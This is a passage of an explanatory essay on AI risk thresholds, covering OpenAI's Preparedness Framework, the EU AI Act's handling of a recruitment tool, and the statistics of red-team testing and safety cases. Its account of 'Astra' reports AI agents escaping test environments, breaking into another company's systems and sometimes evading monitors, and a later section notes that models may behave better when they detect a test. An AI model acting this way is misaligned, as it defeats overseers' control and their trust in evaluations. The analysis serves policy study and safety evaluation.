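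Suppose OpenAI's advisers all agreed that releasing a model carried a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that killed thousands. That risk would be ten times the limit that the nuclear standard sets for 100 deaths. The Preparedness Framework's rules would allow the advisers to decide either way on whether the risk was sufficiently minimized.

OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for using capability thresholds instead of estimating probabilities. Nuclear engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a comparable record of how often people with a powerful AI model try to start a pandemic, so any figure would largely be a guess. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes structured safety arguments like those in aviation and nuclear power as a goal, but warns that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI because each new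 level of capability brings new complexity. Capability thresholds at least let testers check for danger before anything has gone wrong.

However, somebody had to decide that 1 in 10,000 a year was the most risk a British reactor's neighbour should bear. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk, but they could not get that limit from pump records. Britain's health and safety authority published its reasoning for public discussion in 1988, after an inquiry into a proposed power station at Sizewell recommended this. OpenAI could likewise state what level of risk it considers acceptable, even if it can't yet prove that a model meets that level. Critics could then argue about the level itself, separately from whether OpenAI's tests are any good.

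### Marginal risk and the rival clause

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with, and the Preparedness Framework uses more than one. The biological High threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, but another clause lets OpenAI consider what rivals have released since then.

Under that clause, OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It must then judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

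Suppose, hypothetically, that the yearly chance of novices carrying out a severe biological attack was 10 in 10,000 with the tools of 2021. A rival then releases a poorly guarded model, and the chance rises to 100 in 10,000. If OpenAI then released its own model, the chance would be 101 in 10,000 with full safeguards or 105 with weaker ones.

After a weakly guarded release by OpenAI, the risk of an attack is more than ten times what it was in 2021 and 5% higher than on the day before the release. Weakening the safeguards accounts for an increase of 4 in 10,000 in the annual probability of an attack. If the attack would kill 5,000 people, that increase amounts to two expected deaths a year, though an official might consider it negligible.

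OpenAI defends the clause by arguing that a rival's release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Those safeguards also block some legitimate work. If a would-be attacker can use the rival's model instead, the safeguards would hinder researchers who rely on OpenAI's model while adding little safety. On this view, sticking to the 2021 baseline means ignoring the rival's model.

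A critic can reply that the clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but the required margin could be tiny. Small increases can also add up to a large one. If ten releases in a row each raised the danger 5% above the previous level, the chance in the example would rise from 100 to about 163 in 10,000, although each company could truthfully say it had added very little. Measuring each release against a fixed baseline, such as 2021, shows the total increase.

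Both baselines are useful. Today's world is the right comparison for estimating what one release will change, while 2021 is better for judging whether the industry as a whole has made people less safe. The condition about overall risk is the clause's main protection, but it depends on how OpenAI itself interprets the word "meaningfully".

### What happened when a model reached Critical

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve security. Then, on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which had not been involved in the break-in (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It suspended any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. In *OpenAI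 slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. She noted that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that, as a precaution, the company's largest planned training run of this kind was on hold, and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. Two days later the company released Astra broadly, but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

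The rating required judgement. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. But OpenAI also reported that Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and that Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Whether these results amount to breaking into "many hardened" systems depends on how one reads "many" and "hardened", and OpenAI chose the cautious reading.

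Later evidence supports that choice. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rates Critical. Both broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

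OpenAI's decision that the safeguards were adequate is harder to assess. Version 2 calls for halting further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it promised to revise the framework, but as of early December it does not appear to have published a new version. It described its safeguards in posts and in the system card, but kept some details private to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI thus decided what safeguards a Critical model needs and judged that Astra had them within four weeks of raising the alarm.

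Some of the published results are impressive. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI has other layers of protection, and how much testing would justify confidence in them depends on the standard of evidence. OpenAI has not published a refusal rate or evasion rate that would have stopped the release.

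Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. A stricter standard would have protected the public from attackers using Astra, but it would also have left more of those weaknesses open to attackers using other tools.

### Catastrophe and present harms

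A broader objection is that a framework like this puts possible catastrophes ahead of harms that are already happening. Gebru, Bender and colleagues made this argument in a 2023 statement responding to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They wrote that a focus on hypothetical risks ignores actual harms from AI today, such as worker exploitation and the concentration of power.

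The housing tool, for example, could treat disabled applicants unfairly in 1,000 cities without meeting OpenAI's criteria. In one city, the tool with its recheck passes over about 60 people in serious need each year. In 1,000 similar cities, it would pass over about 60,000. Even if one in a hundred of them died as a result, the 600 deaths would fall short of "thousands". The harm would also be spread over many months, cities could remedy much of it by reviewing the files, and it would not be net new, because caseworkers already made such mistakes in 2021.

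OpenAI responds that the Preparedness Framework is only one of its policies. The system card that rates Astra's cyber skills also includes tests on hateful content, self-harm and the protection of users under 18. A separate policy for catastrophes makes sense, because ordinary product testing will not reveal whether a model can design a virus, and a company can't learn to prevent pandemics by trial and error. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected death toll as 100 certain deaths, but it is much easier to neglect.

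There is also some evidence that worrying about one kind of harm need not reduce concern about the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. But the study measured public opinion, and a company with a limited number of safety researchers might behave differently.

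The reply doesn't mention that the policies differ in how binding they are. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to holding back a model until its safeguards are adequate, and in August 2026 it helped halt part of the company's research. The framework makes no such commitment about discrimination. OpenAI could answer the objection by naming a gap in error rates between groups at which it would delay a release, without having to call unequal treatment a catastrophe.

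## The EU AI Act: risk levels for fundamental rights

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes no commitment about discrimination, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 will soon require companies that sell certain AI systems in the EU to look for it. The Act aims to protect health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, such as dignity, privacy and equal treatment, while supporting innovation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and a law firm's marked-up copy, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the changes.

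### The levels

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels, mostly according to what people use them for:

| Level | Examples | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Harmful manipulation; some social scoring; inferring emotions at work or school | Ban, with some exceptions | February 2025 |
| High-risk | Recruitment tools; safety components of some regulated products | Risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products |
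| Transparency duties | Chatbots; AI-generated images and sound | People must be able to tell that AI is involved | August 2026, with a short extension for some existing systems |
| The rest | Spam filters | Voluntary codes of conduct | Not applicable |

Even the bans required fine judgements. Police may use live facial recognition in public to find a suspect only for listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. No study could show that the threshold should be four years rather than three.

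General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules that depend on their capabilities. Providers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", and one test for this is whether its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

### Following a recruitment tool through the Act

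Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applications, scores each one and produces a shortlist. Its customers include a supermarket chain and a public hospital. In the Act's terms, the company is the provider and its customers are deployers.

The company first has to classify the tool. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that puts every CV into the same format might qualify. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants is profiling. *Employment Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines also treat tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk. According to Angene (2026), in *EU Commission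 publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool may still be high-risk when a manager makes the final decision, if it materially influences that decision.

Companies decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, though they must document their reasons and register the system. The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as noted in the part on general principles, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Orwat and colleagues describe setting the boundary of the high-risk level as a choice between the error of burdening a harmless system and the error of missing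 a dangerous one. Toxicologists face the same choice when they read borderline slides.

Next, the company must set up a risk management process to identify, estimate and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This duty covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If most shops in a town bought the same tool, one bad score could shut an applicant out of all those shops. The company might leave this risk out because no change to the software would obviously fix it.

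The company must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Suppose it uses 200 past applications, 90 of them from people whom experienced recruiters had rated as qualified, and the tool misses 18 of those 90, or 20%. Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges or by what standard. In practice the company decides, because most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. It could call 20% acceptable because human screeners miss 25%, or unacceptable because a human recheck would cut the figure to 10%.

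Finally, the hospital must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it uses the tool. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the hospital describes how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool is likely to affect, what harms those groups face, how staff will oversee the tool, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The hospital then sends the results to the regulator. Article 27 does not set a level of risk at which the hospital would have to give up the tool.

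The supermarket appears to have no duty to carry out such an assessment. The duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance tools. The European Commission's *Recital 96* connects the duty on private companies to tasks in the public interest, such as education, healthcare and housing. Limiting the duty in this way is defensible, since people often cannot go elsewhere for a public service, but a qualified applicant whom the tool rejects loses the chance of a job whether or not the employer provides one. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the duty on public bodies is only a minimum, so national authorities may examine a tool more rigorously before using it. The duties on providers, though, are the same across the EU.

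### What the rights mean

A company can't estimate a risk to dignity without deciding what would violate it. People who assess a risk can reasonably disagree about which values and concepts to apply, a problem Orwat and colleagues call normative ambiguity. They examine dignity, privacy, fairness and the common good.

One legal test of dignity, the "object formula", prohibits treating people as mere objects for others' ends. The recruitment tool scores an applicant using patterns in other people's data, and it can't give reasons the way an interviewer could. It is unclear whether this makes the applicant a mere object, and Orwat and colleagues find that nobody has yet turned the idea into criteria precise enough for a risk assessment. The right to dignity is inviolable, so if scoring people did violate it, reducing the tool's error rate would not make the scoring acceptable.

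Privacy has at least two meanings in European law. If it means control over one's data, a clear notice and a right to correct mistakes do much to protect it. German constitutional law also connects privacy to the free development of personality. On that reading, the company should worry about applicants who stop posting political opinions online because they suspect a machine will read them. Common privacy metrics, such as differential privacy, miss this harm because they measure only how well a dataset hides the individuals in it.

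Fairness can mean treating groups alike or considering each person individually. Orwat and colleagues cite a Finnish credit case in which a tribunal objected to judging one person's creditworthiness from statistics about other people. By that standard, a hiring tool that treats men and women identically could still be unfair to every applicant, because it scores each of them using data about others.

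The common good is the vaguest of the four. It might include trust in employers, or how the benefits and risks of automated hiring are shared across society. Orwat and colleagues note that the Act doesn't address how risks and benefits are distributed, or chilling effects that discourage people from speaking freely. They also criticise the Act for leaving the media off its list of high-risk areas. Assessors who follow the Act may therefore never look for these harms, just as users of a trimmed NIST framework might not look for environmental damage.

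### Two fairness measures, two verdicts

The company's test of 200 applications included equal numbers of men and women. More of the men had been rated as qualified:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Rated as qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Shortlisted | 50 | 26 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 48 | 24 |
| **Share of all applicants shortlisted** | **50%** | **26%** |
| **Share of qualified applicants shortlisted** | **80%** | **80%** |

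Demographic parity compares the share of male applicants who make the shortlist with the share of female applicants who do. The tool fails this measure badly, because a man is almost twice as likely to make the shortlist as a woman. Another measure, equal opportunity, compares only qualified applicants. The tool passes this one, because qualified men and women make the shortlist at the same rate.

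The company could achieve demographic parity by shortlisting 38 men and 38 women, which keeps the list at 76. If it chose the best candidates, it would shortlist all 30 qualified women but at most 38 of the 60 qualified men, or 63%. The results on the two measures would then be reversed. To satisfy both measures with a list of 76, the company would have to make the tool worse on purpose. At best, it would shortlist 19 qualified women and 19 unqualified ones, and reject 11 qualified women.

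More testing won't settle which measure is right, but it matters whether the recruiters rated the past applications accurately. If they did, there is a strong case for equal opportunity, because it gives qualified people the same chance whatever their sex. If they tended to underrate women, the figure of 30 is too low and the tool's perfect score partly reflects their bias. Veale makes a similar point about the assumptions behind data in *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, noting that school grades do not always measure achievement and that recorded crimes are only those somebody observed. Even with perfect ratings, someone could favour demographic parity because women had fewer chances to gain the qualifications.

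Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not name a measure. Orwat and colleagues warn that if regulators adopted a single measure, they would be choosing one concept of justice for all of society. Different fields may need different concepts. In medicine it is usually worse to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm, while in criminal law it is usually worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. A company can at least publish both rows of the table, so that a court or customer can see what the company's preferred measure leaves out.

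Fairness tests can also conflict with privacy. Checking for bias against disabled applicants or ethnic minorities requires processing data about disability or ethnicity, which EU law specially protects. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems do this in exceptional cases. In 2026, legislators gave up a little more privacy for a better chance of finding discrimination. They amended the Act to extend the permission to deployers and to providers of other systems, provided that the processing is strictly necessary and other data would not suffice.

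### Can rights be scored?

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which suggests that an assessor could score each rights violation by severity. Orwat and colleagues object to placing violations on "a sliding scale from trivial to serious". They argue that such a scale implies people can lose part of a right, whereas rights are moral boundaries that the state may cross only in narrow circumstances. They add that accepting a risk to some percentage of the population denies those people equal moral worth.

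Orwat and colleagues explain that European courts allow limits on most rights. Under Article 52 of the Charter, a limit must have a legal basis, serve a legitimate aim and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive alternative would achieve the aim, and proportionate to that aim.

The objection to any scale is too strong, because this reasoning involves degrees of seriousness. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police investigating a robbery wanted the names and addresses of people who had used SIM cards in a stolen phone. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was not a serious interference with privacy, so it could be justified even if the crime was not serious. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy's well-known account of how courts balance rights uses a scale of light, moderate and serious.

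But a court does not add these grades up. Suppose the recruitment tool also analyses recordings of applicants' voices, and an assessor scores the tool's benefits at 8 and the loss of privacy at 3. Despite the surplus of 5, a court could find the recordings unnecessary if the tool would work just as well without them. It could also reject them if they destroyed the essence of the right to privacy. A large benefit cannot make up for either failure, although it could in an average.

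Legislators used the same test when they added two bans to the Act in 2026, one on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent and one on systems that create child sexual abuse material. The bans restrict free expression and the freedom to run a business. The European Parliament and Council defend these restrictions as proportionate in the recitals, which give the reasons for the law. They note, for instance, that the ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. They don't quantify free expression or the harm to victims.

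The claim about moral worth is also too broad. Every hiring method wrongly rejects some people. An employer that accepts a 20% miss rate doesn't treat anyone as worth less if the errors fall evenly and nobody could easily prevent them. The argument is much stronger when errors fall mainly on one group, as they did on disabled applicants for housing.

Scores can help a regulator decide which systems to inspect first, and some schemes for scoring AI models use human rights criteria to grade severity. But a low score does not show that a particular violation is justified.

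### Who makes each choice

The Parliament and Council decided to put recruitment on the high-risk list. The Commission, the EU's executive, can add another use if it falls within an area already on the list and is at least as risky as the uses listed. It must consider how easily people can opt out, how vulnerable they are in relation to the deployer, and how great the benefits would be. It must also consider how easily outcomes can be reversed, but the Act bars it from treating harm to health, safety or rights as easily reversible.

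Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for much of the detail. Once the EU has published their harmonised standards in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system conforming to them meets the matching requirements of the Act. A company may follow another method, but it must then show compliance without this presumption.

Veale listed the value judgements that standards bodies would have to make under the Commission's original proposal for the Act. They might have to decide whether to look for harm to groups as well as individuals, whether assessors must talk to the people affected, and whether to count only harms such as losing a job or also stereotyping that doesn't affect any decision. In another of Veale's examples, someone must decide whether a system that is only 80% confident in its output calls for a red warning. If a standards body sets the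 confidence threshold, it makes a value judgement on behalf of everyone the system affects. If it leaves the threshold to providers, Veale writes, it is "not really placing a standard on the market at all".

The final Act kept most of the open wording that concerned Veale, though legislators softened the requirement that data be free of errors so that it applies only "to the best extent possible". According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the Act's harmonised standards in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It recommends a code of practice instead, which carries no presumption of compliance.

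Until more standards are available, the recruitment company has to choose its own fairness measure, sample size and acceptable miss rate. Its customers then decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Orwat and colleagues consider this inappropriate, because legislators and the highest courts normally decide when a right may be limited. A court asks whether a limit serves the public interest, whereas a company will weigh it against profit. Standards bodies are also unrepresentative, face little judicial oversight and have little experience with fundamental rights.

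This criticism is fair for questions that a legislature could debate, such as which fairness measure should govern hiring, but less convincing for technical details. Parliament could not sensibly set sample sizes for every product, and a rule written for recruitment might be useless for medical devices. The Commission can also adopt its own specifications if it finds a standard inadequate, and regulators can withdraw a system even after its provider has declared it compliant. Legislators could reasonably set acceptable levels and leave engineers to work out how to measure them, but the Act mostly leaves both tasks to the same people.

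### Risk regulation as a choice

The decision to regulate AI by level of risk was itself a value judgement. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that treating AI's harms as risks is a choice with consequences. Risk regulation tends to assume that a technology will go ahead and to look for ways to fix it, and it deals poorly with harms that are hard to measure. For example, Article 9 requires the company to reduce the recruitment tool's risks, but it does not require the company to ask whether employers should score applicants at all.

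The alternative was to give people the same protections whatever the risk. Orwat and colleagues report that the Commission thought this would enforce existing rights law more effectively but rejected it because of the cost. In 2023 the Parliament proposed general principles for all AI systems, but negotiators later dropped them. Orwat and colleagues conclude that the Act accepts some violations of rights in exchange for innovation and lower costs.

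There is good reason for that trade-off. A full risk assessment makes sense for a hospital's hiring tool but would be excessive for a spam filter, and a small firm that had to do one might never build the filter. A regulator that can inspect 50 systems a year will protect more people by choosing recruitment and credit tools than by picking at random. People affected by systems outside the high-risk level keep their rights under data protection and discrimination law.

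*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act still overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were largely cosmetic and mainly bought time. The amendments do reduce some obligations. Employers, for example, once had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now need only support them in learning about it. The largest change is the delay to the high-risk rules. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

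The European Parliament and Council justify the delay on the grounds that missing standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance harder than expected. It would be harsh to penalise a company for misjudging "acceptable" before anyone had published guidance on what the word means. But if the recruitment tool screens 30,000 people a year, the extra 16 months mean that it will screen another 40,000 before the requirements apply.

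Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the postponement left the existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models in place. The new bans on intimate images and child abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after legislators signed them. The timetable therefore reflects a judgement about which harms are most urgent. Applicants whom a recruitment tool wrongly rejects before December 2027 can still sue under discrimination law, but they would first have to find out how the tool had treated them. This difficulty was one of the main reasons for regulating such tools in advance.

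## How much evidence of safety is enough: testing safeguards against misuse

The AI Act requires a recruitment company to test its tool but mostly lets the company decide when the results are good enough. AI laboratories face a similar question when they test the safeguards meant to keep people from using a model to cause large-scale harm. They ban suspicious accounts, filter inputs and outputs, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. None of these safeguards works perfectly, and nobody can test them against every future user.

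A developer can set out its reasons for releasing a model in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and others have since adopted them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

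### From tests to an estimate of harm

The developer has to defend the claim that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not increase expected harm by more than some threshold T, measured, for example, in deaths or dollars a year.

The developer starts by paying a red team to try to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a real attacker would need. The developer then records how long each red-teamer takes to get useful answers, and adds time for the account bans a real attacker would face. Red-teamers earn bonuses for succeeding and should own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer not to find a problem.

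Next, the developer converts this effort into harm. Experts estimate how many novices try to cause the harm each year (a), how much damage a success would do (D), what share of them persist for a given time t (f), and how likely someone who persists that long is to succeed (p). The expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the chance of success averaged over how long people persist. Safeguards lower it by slowing attackers down. If a project would take ten weeks with an unprotected assistant and getting past the safeguards takes another twenty, anyone who gives up before week thirty fails.

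With some invented figures, the developer's results might look like this:

| Situation | Attempts a year | Average chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 1.00% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 20 | 0.15% | 1,000 | 30 |

The assistant with safeguards adds 10 expected deaths a year to the 20 that would happen anyway. The developer releases it if T is 15 but not if T is 5. Clymer and colleagues do not choose a value for T.

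The developer also keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous change within a month. In one simulation, all the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and the risk took three months to cross the threshold. A month would have been fast enough in that case, but Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary and note that it would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days.

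### Uncertain figures and the cost of caution

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false. Much of the evidence for the inputs is expert judgement. Nobody has good records of how many novices attempt a catastrophe each year. If the true number in the example were 60, the assistant would add 30 deaths a year instead of 10.

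A developer can allow for this by choosing cautious figures, but the safety margins multiply together. If it doubles its figures for the number of attempts, the damage and the added chance of success, its estimate rises eightfold, from 10 deaths to 80. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A reader who sees only the 80 also can't tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much from the safety margin. It would be better to publish the best estimate and the margin separately, for the same reason that the housing assessor should publish her error rates separately from her rating.

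### The cost of each mistake

The right amount of caution depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which is the problem of inductive risk. A simple rule makes this exact. The assistant counts as dangerous if the harm it actually adds is above T, and p now stands for the probability, given all the evidence, that it is dangerous. L_a is the loss from approving a dangerous system, and L_b is the loss from blocking a safe one.

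Approving the assistant has an expected loss of p × L_a. Blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_b. Blocking is better when the first figure is larger than the second, which means when

p > L_b / (L_a + L_b)

If approving a dangerous system is 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the regulator should block release whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. This threshold rises to 10% if the ratio is 9 to 1, and to 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. Better tests can change the estimated chance of danger, but they don't affect the threshold.

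The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the ratio is 99 to 1 for society, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage from a catastrophe and all of the loss from a delay. The developer's ratio is then 9.9 to 1, which puts its line at about 9%, compared with 1% for society. If the chance of danger were 5%, the developer would gain by releasing the assistant and the public would lose. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the line.

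The rule assumes that a regulator must either approve or block a release, when it could also allow a limited one or ask for more tests. The rule also compares average losses, but some people think it is wrong to impose even a small risk of death on those who get nothing in return.

### How many clean tests?

Suppose testers send the assistant a series of harmful requests and the safeguards block every one. If the safeguards fail 1% of the time and the tests are independent, the chance that they block n requests in a row is 0.99^n. This chance first falls below 5% at 299 requests, so testers need 299 blocked requests with no failures to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, they need 459.

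| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The numbers in the table come from statistics, but someone has to choose the row and the column. The 160 extra tests in the first row are worth running only if a wrong approval is bad enough. The choice of row matters more. If people send 100,000 harmful requests a year, safeguards with a failure rate of 0.9% would let 900 of them through.

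The probability that a system is safe depends on what the assessor believed before testing as well as on the test results, so "95% confidence" does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe. Suppose an assessor initially thinks it equally likely that the safeguards never fail or that they fail 1% of the time, which would make the assistant dangerous. She will approve it only if the chance of danger is below 1%. After 299 tests without a failure, that chance is still 4.7%. After 459, it is just under 1%, so she can approve. A colleague with the same limit who initially saw only a 10% chance of danger could approve after 299 tests, because his estimate would already be about 0.5%.

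A developer can also get a clean result by repeating the tests. If it ran the 299-test series 14 times on a system that fails 1% of the time, it would have about an even chance of getting at least one clean series to publish.

### Why adversarial tests are different

These calculations treat each test as an independent draw, but an attacker learns from each refusal and changes approach. Someone who finds a weakness can also use it again and tell others. Safeguards that block 99.9% of randomly chosen requests might therefore fail almost every time against someone who knows the weakness.

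Good red teams imitate this behaviour, so their attempts aren't independent either. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats a whole campaign by one expert as a single trial. An expert who makes 299 attempts, each building on the last, has completed one trial. A second trial must start over and use nothing from the first.

Fixed lists of test requests have a milder form of the same problem, because their writers often produce many variants of a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction to a list with 25 variants per template and a modest correlation between their results, which reduces the effective number of tests to about 29% of the actual number. On that basis, 299 tests count as roughly 88 independent tests, and a system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 299 about 41% of the time.

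*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution based on betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each test, bets that the system will do badly on some group of cases. The odds are set so that she can't expect to profit if the system meets its target for every sizeable group. If the system meets this standard, she has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning her dollar into $20, however she picks the tests and whenever she stops. So if she reaches $20, she has good evidence of a weakness. The method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

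Passing such an audit shows less than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor's search would eventually find any sizeable weakness. Someone must also choose the target, and how large a group of requests has to be before poor performance on it counts. If the minimum is 1% of all requests, an auditor could certify a system that always fails on a rarer and more dangerous kind of request.

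### What red-team results can establish

Kaur rejects the view that safety tests are close to worthless and calculates what they can show. If a model fails none of 520 test requests, the size of one widely used public set, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar requests is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This is useful for common harms. But a model that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass the same test about 95% of the time, so passing is very weak evidence about rarer harms.

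The number of tests a regulator needs depends on how bad it considers each kind of mistake. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is dangerous. She also assumes that an acceptable model still fails half as often as a dangerous one, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The regulator then needs 915 tests without a failure if a dangerous model fails 1% of the time, but 92,097 if it fails 1 in 10,000 times. For even rarer harms, no test set of realistic size would be enough, so Kaur concludes that developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger test sets.

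Skilled red teams can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose an expert campaign would break through a dangerous model's safeguards 90% of the time and an acceptable model's 10% of the time. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable. Starting from even odds, two independent failed campaigns reduce the chance that the model is dangerous to 1.2%, and a third reduces it to 0.14%, below the 1% threshold. But if the campaign would succeed against the acceptable model 85% of the time, each failure is only 1.5 times as likely if the model is acceptable, and an assessor would need 12 failed campaigns to get below 1%.

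A red team's success rate therefore means little unless testers also know how the team performs against a model known to be dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the results. Even those results could mislead if the new model behaves better than usual when it detects a test. In a preliminary review of nine public safety documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests. She proposes that developers publish these figures along with the loss ratio and starting odds behind their standard of evidence, which would let critics see the main value judgement.

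### Who has to prove what

Suppose a developer reports 100 clean tests and nothing else. A system that fails 1% of tests would still pass all 100 about 37% of the time. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain that the verdict depends on what the auditor presumes. An auditor who presumes that the system complies approves it because she has no evidence against it, while one who presumes that it does not comply blocks it because she needs more than 100 tests to change her mind. If auditors presume compliance, the developer also has no incentive to give them more information.

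*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes both sides of this dispute. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model is dangerous, and wants tests clear enough to persuade them, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to provide affirmative evidence of safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that manufacturers in mature high-risk industries already bear this burden. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that many such proposals are also based on the fact that developers know more about their models than regulators do.

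The main objection to making companies prove safety is that nobody can prove a powerful model is safe, so a strict rule would amount to a ban. The UK AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Caution also has drawbacks. A commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof*, a post in favour of the requirement, agreed with its conclusion but warned that the US drug regulator has often kept safe and effective medicines from patients.

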